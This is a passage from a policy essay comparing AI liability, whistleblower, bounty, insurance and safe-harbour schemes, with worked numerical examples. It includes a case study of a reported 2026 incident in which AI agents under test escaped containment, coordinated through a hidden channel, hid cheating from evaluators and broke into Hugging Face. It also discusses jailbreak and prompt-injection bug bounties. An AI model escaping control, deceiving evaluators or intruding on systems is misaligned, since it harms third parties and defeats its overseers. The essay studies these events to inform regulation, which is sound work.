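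The developer could remove trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

If a doctor used the product to choose a dose and the dose was wrong, the patient could sue the doctor but not a developer that had met these conditions. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) quotes the bill's author as saying the bill does not give AI blanket immunity, because professionals remain responsible for their advice.

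The RISE Act bases immunity on what a developer discloses about its product, not on how safe the product is. A developer that discloses frequent dosing errors gets the same immunity as one whose product rarely makes them. Disclosure might still make patients safer, since doctors could avoid the worse product. But the bill does nothing about a model that helps an amateur with a weapon, because no professional or client is involved.

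The rule on updates also weakens a developer's incentive to look for problems. A developer that discovers a serious new failure in its product has 30 days to update its documents, and it loses immunity only if missing that deadline causes a later harm. If it never discovers the failure, the 30 days never begin. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, but that would be hard to prove.

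AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction in June 2025. The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as the other pending federal bills.

### Finding your own violations in Texas

Texas has enacted a safe harbour that gives companies a better incentive to look for problems. Its AI law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers matters such as discrimination and systems that encourage self-harm or crime. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, a law-firm summary, lists several defences. A company isn't liable if another person used its system in a prohibited way, or if the company discovered the violation through user feedback or its own testing. This includes red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

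Following state guidelines or a recognised framework for managing AI risk can also protect a company. Greenberg Traurig says the company must be in "substantial compliance" with the framework, which leaves some room for mistakes. The state must also give a company the chance to correct a violation before taking enforcement action.

A Texas company therefore has a reason to test its system thoroughly, because finding a violation can protect the company. The law also bars the state from seeking a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. This exemption is reasonable for a discriminatory hiring tool, which does no harm until someone uses it, but it would be a serious flaw in a law against dangerous training runs, because a model could escape or a thief could steal it before its developer released it.

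### Testing a model without permission

An outside researcher who wants to find out whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack has to ask it to, which may break the company's terms of service. The company can then close the researcher's account. The researcher also risks legal action under American laws against computer misuse and against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.

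In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent AI testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) set out what Congress could do. It noted that leading companies had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to report problems, but few had kept the promise. Some companies supported legal protection, but several had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them.

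Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to extend a proposed safe harbour for social media research to generative AI platforms. They also proposed expanding the Department of Defense's planned bug bounty for security flaws in AI models to include unsafe behaviour. Legal protection would remove a deterrent to testing and a bounty would give people a reason to do it, much as protection and rewards do for whistleblowing.

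A developer could object that criminals would also call themselves researchers. To the company, a safety test and a real attempt to get weapons instructions may look identical. Klyman and colleagues reply that the protection would apply only to research done under strict rules, and that foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway. They go too far in claiming that testing adds no risk, since a published attack can help people who would never have found it themselves. Requiring researchers to register beforehand and keep dangerous details confidential would reduce the risk but exclude some capable amateurs.

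### What the companies now pay for

The companies have since expanded the paid part of this arrangement but still control much of the testing. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, describes the programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and argues that they are too narrow. The payments and conditions below are taken from that post.

OpenAI's main safety programme covers harmful actions by its AI agents, such as following an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email. The programme had rewarded six reports in total, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation for so few and such small rewards is that the systems are robust. But OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't rule out that few people know about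 the programme or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly.

A separate OpenAI programme offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer all five of the company's test questions about biological dangers. The programme covers one model in one product and lasts about three months. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for similar discoveries. Both companies select participants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google pays up to $20,000 for problems such as an AI system leaking a user's private data, but it doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text.

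OpenAI's announcement of its main programme requires an attack to work at least half the time. The company needs some way to distinguish a real flaw from a fluke, but this threshold could exclude dangerous attacks. If an attack works 10 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 20 times has a chance of

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 per cent

of succeeding at least once. The programme's rules do allow less reliable attacks if the result is serious enough, though the researcher has to prove that it wasn't a fluke. The post would accept a much lower success rate, perhaps even a single success.

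The non-disclosure agreements are a more serious limitation. A company has good reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret until it has fixed the flaw. But if the company decides not to fix it, the tester may be unable to warn anyone. California's SB 53 protects only employees, so it would not protect an outside tester who broke the agreement by warning the Attorney General. A safe harbour could protect researchers who report confidentially to a public authority, regardless of the terms of their contract.

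The post's suggestions would make the programmes fairer. Companies could publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, open more programmes to the public, and pay far more for the most dangerous discoveries. The post also raises the possibility that other organisations could offer large rewards for exposing a laboratory that secretly builds dangerous systems. That would be much closer to Hanson's idea, though no fine would fund the rewards.

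### Combining a safe harbour with a bounty

The same law could include both a fine-insured bounty, which rewards people for exposing a violation, and a safe harbour, which rewards compliance or openness. Ball's shield, for example, would block lawsuits over misuse but wouldn't stop the state from fining a developer for breaking a safety law.

Certification could also give bounty hunters a clearer offence to prove, such as a developer telling its certifier that it ran a test it had skipped. Under Ball's proposal, a developer that deceives its certifier loses the shield, but only if somebody finds out. A fine for the deceit and a bounty for reporting it would give the developer's staff a reason to come forward. The same bounty could apply to reports of certifiers that knowingly ignored violations, so the commission wouldn't have to find them all itself.

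An exemption for developers that report themselves early is harder to design. Suppose a violation is worth $30 million to a developer, the fine is $200 million, and hunters expose one violation in four. The expected fine is $50 million, which exceeds the gain and so deters the developer. But if reporting within 30 days cancelled the fine, the developer could break the law, report on the 29th day and keep the $30 million.

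The exemption would therefore have to require the developer to stop at once, give up what it had gained and report before anyone else filed a case. For a forbidden training run, giving up the gain would mean deleting the model and anything derived from it. Even this would not help if the model caused harm in the first month. The exemption makes most sense for accidental violations, such as those a company finds through its own testing, which the Texas law already treats leniently.

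A full exemption could also hurt employees. An engineer who warned her manager about a violation would lose her chance of a bounty if the company then reported itself. Under the SEC's rules, a whistleblower in her position can still receive an award. A bounty law could do something similar by charging a company that reports early a reduced fine of, say, $10 million and paying it to the engineer. The company would rather pay $10 million than face an expected fine of $50 million, and the engineer could go to her manager first without giving up her reward.

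If nearly every developer reported itself, professional bounty hunters would leave for lack of cases, and only a silent developer's own employees would be left to report it.

A safe harbour for researchers would help bounty hunters too, because they could test a developer's systems without fear of a ban or a lawsuit. But responsible researchers normally tell the developer about a flaw first, so that it can fix the problem. A bounty hunter who did that would give the developer time to destroy evidence or claim credit for reporting itself. The law could let her give her evidence to a public authority first and get a dated receipt, which would preserve her claim to the bounty while the developer fixed the flaw.

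Even with this protection, outside testers could show only that a public model gives help that its developer promised to block. It would still take an insider to expose a forbidden model that the company never released.

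## One violation and one real incident under every scheme

The schemes are easier to compare when they all face the same violation. The case below is invented, as are its numbers.

### The skipped test

The law requires a developer to run a safety test before releasing a model. Skipping the test gains the developer $200 million, mostly because it can start selling sooner, but adds a 1 per cent chance that the model causes $50 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $500 million. The developer can pay at most $10 billion. If it skips the test, 100 employees will know. The developer cares only about the average outcome, so it will run the test if skipping costs it more than $200 million on average.

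A $1 million fine, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, wouldn't deter this developer, which would keep $199 million even if conviction were certain. A 20 per cent reward would be $200,000, and even the entire fine wouldn't cover the $1.1 million that an engineer might lose in two years out of work. Protection against retaliation might persuade more people to report, but the developer would still pay only $1 million.

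Now suppose the state pays bounties and can impose larger fines. If each of the 100 employees independently has a 1 per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If every exposure leads to a conviction, a fine above about $315 million deters the developer. Hanson's formula gives a higher fine, about $790 million before enforcement costs, because it uses the $500 million of expected harm instead of the $200 million gain.

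Charging for the risk instead of waiting for the harm keeps both fines below 2 per cent of the $50 billion harm, so this developer can pay them without an insurer. A start-up with $100 million would still need an insurer, because without one it would lose at most $63 million on average, however large the fine was.

Secret payments also cost more when more insiders know about the violation. If the bounty is $10 million, buying the silence of all 100 employees would cost more than $1 billion, five times the developer's gain. If only eight people know, their silence would cost about $80 million, leaving the developer a profit of $120 million. The developer may not need to pay everyone, since some employees would never report it, but it has to guess which ones.

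Under ordinary liability, the developer faces a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, an average loss of $100 million, so it skips the test. Strict liability and negligence differ little here, because a court would probably treat skipping a required test as careless.

Damages for near misses could cover the other $400 million of expected harm. If skipping the test leads to a near miss 10 per cent of the time, this would take extra damages of $4 billion per near miss. Deterring this developer would only take extra damages above $1 billion, which would raise the average cost of skipping the test above $200 million.

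At the amounts insurers seem willing to sell, compulsory insurance does little to deter the developer from skipping the test. With $500 million of cover, skipping it would raise a fair premium by only $5 million. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer ran the test, it would not raise the premium at all. Full cover of $50 billion would raise the premium by $500 million and deter the developer if the insurer could see the test results, but nobody sells such a policy.

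A full safe harbour removes the $100 million of expected liability. If the developer can get the safe harbour without running the test, it keeps the whole $200 million. If the safe harbour is voluntary and requires the test, the developer can refuse it, skip the test and still be $100 million ahead. It will therefore accept the safe harbour only if protection from other lawsuits, plus any extra business, is worth more than $100 million.

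### Changing the numbers

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows whether the developer runs the test when the fine follows Hanson's formula.

| Change | Expected cost of ordinary liability | Fine needed to deter | Fine under Hanson's formula | Result under Hanson's fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $315 million | $790 million | Tests |
| Only eight employees know | $100 million | $2.6 billion | $6.5 billion | Tests |
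| Half of exposures lead to conviction | $100 million | $630 million | $1.6 billion | Tests |
| Skipping gains $50 million | $100 million | $79 million | $790 million | Tests |
| Chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent | $10 million | $315 million | $79 million | Skips |
| Chance of catastrophe is 3 per cent | $300 million | $315 million | $2.4 billion | Tests |
| Developer has only $100 million | $1 million | None is enough without an insurer | $790 million | Skips without an insurer |

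Ordinary liability fails to deter the developer in the original case, but it would be enough if the gain were only $50 million, if the chance of catastrophe were 3 per cent, or if the developer had more than $20 billion to lose.

The $1 million fine is too small to deter the violation in any row. At a 63 per cent chance of conviction, a prosecutor would have to prove 316 separate violations to overcome the cap.

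Hanson's fine fails to deter when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, because the expected harm is then $50 million and the developer gains $200 million by skipping the test. Under his formula, skipping the test is worthwhile whenever the chance is below 0.4 per cent. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 0.1 or 1 per cent therefore also disagree about whether the fine should deter the developer. A legislature that wants every developer to run the test should base the fine on what developers gain by skipping it, which is usually easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe.

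The bounty depends most on the chance of detection. If that chance falls below 2 per cent, the fine needed to deter the violation exceeds the developer's $10 billion. A chance that low would require almost total loyalty from a group of 100 employees, but less from a group of two or three.

Near-miss damages similarly depend on how often near misses happen. If near misses follow 4 per cent of skipped tests, damages must take the developer's entire $10 billion to close the gap. At 1 per cent, taking everything the developer owns raises the expected cost only to $200 million, so the developer is indifferent between running the test and skipping it. If near misses are any rarer, it skips the test.

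### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the platform while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to a complaint that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack.

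Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on the incident in August. The date Hugging Face noticed the intrusion comes from Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet despite restrictions | One OpenAI team |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
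| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal system and takes it offline | Incident responders |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from about 13 or 14 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
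| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

OpenAI's staff were the first to see the dangerous behaviour, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had observed in late May that agents had built a message board, but the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not realise this or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

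The account of who knew in May comes from OpenAI alone. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research (2026), which published the same investigation, gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, which also excludes May.

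### Looking for a broken rule

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law firm ZwillGen summarises these incidents as cases in which a model's behaviour kills or seriously injures someone, puts the system beyond control, or creates a material risk of one of these outcomes.

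A broader reporting duty might have helped. SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent (Wharton, *Developments in Accountable AI*). If what the team saw in late May had counted as an incident, the state would have received a report by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

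OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would give an employee a much clearer violation to report.

SB 53 also penalises large developers that make false statements or break their own safety frameworks, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes. So a court could still find that OpenAI broke the law in how it ran the tests, if its framework had promised something stricter.

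Hacking laws don't fit this incident well. Mondaq points out that the federal computer crime statute requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim looks more promising, because OpenAI chose to turn off safeguards and test the models in an environment that failed to contain them. A coalition of 15 state attorneys general has also suggested that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*.

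### Who could have claimed a reward

Probably nobody could have claimed a whistleblower reward. An SEC award would require a securities violation that led to more than $1 million in sanctions, such as lying to investors about how safely OpenAI ran its tests. A *qui tam* suit would require a false claim to the government. The chip bill covers only export violations, and SB 53 offers no reward.

The team that noticed the behaviour in May could have complained to a manager, but SB 53 might not have protected them if they had warned the state. They would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the law or creating a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and an agent getting onto the internet without permission isn't obviously that serious. The federal whistleblower bill's "substantial and specific danger" test would probably have been easier for them to meet. The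 attorneys general have since asked OpenAI not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing.

If a fine-insured bounty law had required developers to stop a test whenever an agent escaped its restrictions, someone on the team could have filed a claim in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. A claim filed after the 27 June alert would have left two weeks. Both periods are far too short for a trial, so either claim would have prevented the break-in only if a judge could halt the tests while the case was pending.

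The employees might not have filed if they thought they were looking at a technical fault. A bounty could have given one of them a reason to investigate, or to withhold what she knew from colleagues who might file first. OpenAI's leaders already lacked information that others in the company had, and competition for the bounty could have made that worse.

Hugging Face would have struggled to claim the bounty, since it could prove that someone had broken in but didn't know who. OpenAI made the connection itself and announced its involvement a day later. Under Hanson's rules, such a quick confession would reduce the fine and leave no bounty to claim. A hunter could argue that the real violation was continuing the tests after the warnings in May and June, which OpenAI had not confessed so quickly. The law would need to specify which of these events starts the period for a quick confession.

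### Who could sue

Hugging Face has the most direct claim, but it was not a party to the first lawsuit over the incident. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement, Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for collaborating. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its cyber tools. Liability depends on victims being willing to sue, and a victim may prefer a good relationship with a powerful company in the same industry.

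Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first suit in September 2026. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It seeks an order to stop OpenAI from accessing computers without permission, including through its agents, but does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

LASST argues that OpenAI's agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission and that people at the company caused this with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also relies on California's rule that a company can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. That rule removes a defence but doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI was at fault.

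State officials have also gone to court. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. California sued over the hack in November and is seeking court-ordered changes (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). An order to change how OpenAI tests models could prevent another incident more directly than damages would. But these suits came months after the break-in, and each required a non-profit or an elected official to decide to sue.

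Near-miss damages would give Hugging Face more reason to sue, because the incident itself did limited harm. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators agrees, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it may be the last warning we get.

Under Hanson's foom formula, much would depend on the jury. Three of his eight conditions clearly apply, because the systems acted as agents, could do a wide range of tasks and took other people's data. A jury might also find that they deceived people, that OpenAI monitored them negligently and that they fought their owner for control. OpenAI reports that some models tried to hide their cheating from evaluators and that agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems, but it is debatable whether either helped cause the harm at Hugging Face.

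Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million, an invented figure, and the law set Hanson's fixed sum at $1 million and his multiplier at 2. Damages would be ($1 million + $5 million) × 2^3 = $48 million if three of his conditions were met, and $384 million if six were. Weil's method would require experts to estimate how close the same system came to causing a catastrophe. They would have unusually good evidence, because OpenAI keeps detailed records of its agents' actions and written reasoning, but the best of it would belong to OpenAI, the defendant.

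A developer safe harbour on Ball's terms would not have blocked a suit by Hugging Face, because it covers misuse by others, not a model that escapes its developer's own tests. The Texas safe harbour could have shielded OpenAI from a civil penalty under the state's AI law, because it bars the state from seeking one over a system that nobody has deployed. The model that drove most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

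### What insurance might cover

OpenAI does not appear to have said what its insurance policies cover. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a general liability or cyber policy might pay, unless it contained one of the new AI exclusions. Such a policy might also pay OpenAI's lawyers in the LASST case, where there are no damages to cover. If Hugging Face had its own cyber policy, that insurer could pay for the clean-up and then try to recover the money from OpenAI.

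LASST's theory could threaten OpenAI's insurance cover. California law exempts insurers from paying for losses that a client causes wilfully, so an insurer could cite a finding of wilful blindness as a reason not to pay. A victim who wants the insurer to pay would do better to prove carelessness. Under a fine-insured bounty, the insurer would have to pay in either case and then recover what it could from OpenAI.

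An insurer responsible for a large fine might have asked why hacking tests resumed on 7 July, two days after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised an internal system. But it would have needed to employ people who understood the incident and to hear about it within those two days, since an annual inspection would have come far too late.

### Whether bounties act earlier and pay more

Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* claims two main advantages for fine-insured bounties. The first, over liability insurance, is that they are preventive, because breaking a rule triggers the fine even if no disaster follows. The second, over whistleblower rewards, is that they pay informers "close to 100% of the fine".

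The first claim is right about liability. In the skipped-test case, a hunter could file before the model was released, whereas a victim would have to wait for an injury. But existing whistleblower programmes can also act before harm. Neither the Merrill Lynch award nor the Illumina settlement depended on the feared harm happening, and the chip bill would work the same way. Acting before harm therefore depends on having a rule to enforce, not on bounties in particular, and no rule clearly applies in the Hugging Face case.

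The second claim is true if the fine is the same. On a $790 million fine, a whistleblower reward of 10 to 30 per cent would be between $79 million and $237 million, and a full bounty would be $790 million. But the size of the fine matters more than the share the whistleblower receives. A full bounty on the site's suggested $1 million fine would be less than 1 per cent of the $279 million that one SEC whistleblower received in 2023.

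Paying everything to the informer also lets the developer recover the money through a friend, who claims the whole $790 million and hands it back. The developer then keeps its $200 million gain. If the informer's share were 20 per cent, the trick would still cost the developer $632 million, so it would run the test. The share could rise to almost 75 per cent before the trick became profitable.

The site also argues that the success of American whistleblower programmes should make us more confident in bounties. That success suggests that money brings in more reports and better cases. It provides much less evidence about whether private parties should run the cases or whether insurers would guarantee the fines, the two features that set Hanson's proposal apart.

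### Which schemes work together

Extinction Bounties suggests layering the tools, with licences setting the rules, bounties enforcing them and insurers monitoring compliance. Some layers strengthen one another. In the skipped-test case, ordinary liability costs the developer $100 million on average, so the fine only has to add the other $100 million of average cost needed to deter it. At a 63 per cent chance of conviction, the fine needed falls from $315 million to $158 million. A full safe harbour would remove that liability and raise the fine back to $315 million.

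Protection and rewards also make each other more effective. If together they raised each employee's chance of informing from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of exposure would rise from 63 to 87 per cent and a fine of $231 million would be enough.

Both work best with a clear rule. A mandatory test with mandatory disclosure gives informers something definite to prove and helps insurers judge whether a developer is careful. Insurance makes it possible to collect fines and near-miss damages from smaller developers, to the extent that insurers will cover them.

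Rewards could also correct a weakness in liability. A developer that fears near-miss damages has a reason to avoid tests that might reveal danger, or to hide the results. Hiding them becomes risky if the law requires the tests and rewards employees who report missing results. But people may still write less down, so the legislature would also need to require records and punish their destruction.

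Other combinations conflict:

- A generous discount for developers that report themselves reduces the income of bounty hunters and can cost an employee her reward, unless the law reserves a payment for her.
- Insurance weakens a fine if the insurer cannot observe the client's conduct and must bear the whole fine itself.
- Confidentiality agreements in AI safety bug bounties can stop testers from taking their evidence to a regulator or a court.
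- Full bounty fines and full near-miss damages charge for the same risk twice. In the skipped-test case, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion for $500 million of expected harm.

Double charging does little harm if the rule is clear, because the developer can run the test and avoid both payments. If the rule is vague, double charging could deter developers from useful work. A legislature that wants both fines and liability could subtract expected damages from the harm in Hanson's formula. With ordinary liability alone, that would reduce the fine from $790 million to about $630 million.

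### The schemes side by side

The first table applies the five choices to each scheme.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who detects | Who pays | Who receives | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-insured bounty | A broken rule | Bounty hunters, including insiders | The insurer, which may recover from the offender | The hunter and the state | Harm divided by the chance of detection, plus enforcement costs |
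| SEC programme and chip bill | A broken rule | Insiders and outside analysts | The offender | The informer and the government | 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected goes to the informer |
| *Qui tam* | A false claim to the government | Mostly insiders | The offender | The relator and the government | Triple the loss plus penalties, of which the relator gets 15 to 30 per cent |
| Whistleblower protection | Retaliation | The employee | The employer | The employee | Lost pay, sometimes doubled |
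| Ordinary liability | Harm | The victim | The developer or its insurer | The victim | The victim's loss |
| Near-miss damages | A smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe | The victim | The developer or its insurer | The victim, perhaps with a public fund | The loss plus a charge for the catastrophic risk |
| Compulsory insurance | A risky activity | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, then any claimants | The expected claims plus costs |
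| Developer safe harbour | Meeting a standard or disclosing information | A certifier, agency or court | Victims, who lose their claims | The developer | The liability avoided |
| Researcher safe harbour | Testing in good faith | Outside researchers | Nobody | The researcher, as legal protection | No payment |

The second covers what each costs to run, how people are most likely to abuse it, and what evidence exists.

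| Scheme | Main running cost | Main abuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-insured bounty | Hunters' time, trials and premiums | Staged violations, false evidence and paid silence | No complete example; New York's idling law and cartel experiments test parts of it |
| SEC programme and chip bill | Officials who check tips and bring cases | Useless tips, and waiting for penalties to grow | Some evidence that the SEC programme reduced fraud; the chip bill is untested |
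| *Qui tam* | Investigations and long lawsuits | Weak or opportunistic suits | Larger rewards brought more cases without an obvious loss of quality |
| Whistleblower protection | Employment disputes | Reports that employees make to avoid dismissal | AI laws are too new to judge |
| Ordinary liability | Lawyers and courts | Hiding evidence | Long use for accidents, but apparently no jury verdict in the chatbot cases |
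| Near-miss damages | Expert estimates of catastrophic risk | Suppressing visible failures, or seeking an injury for the money | None from real cases |
| Compulsory insurance | Premiums and inspections | Carelessness by insured developers, and use of insurers they own | Mixed; nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent |
| Developer safe harbour | Audits and supervision of certifiers | Choosing the most lenient certifier | California removed the shield before passing its law |
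| Researcher safe harbour | Screening researchers and protecting their findings | Criminals who claim to be researchers | A few small company programmes, but no broad legal shield |
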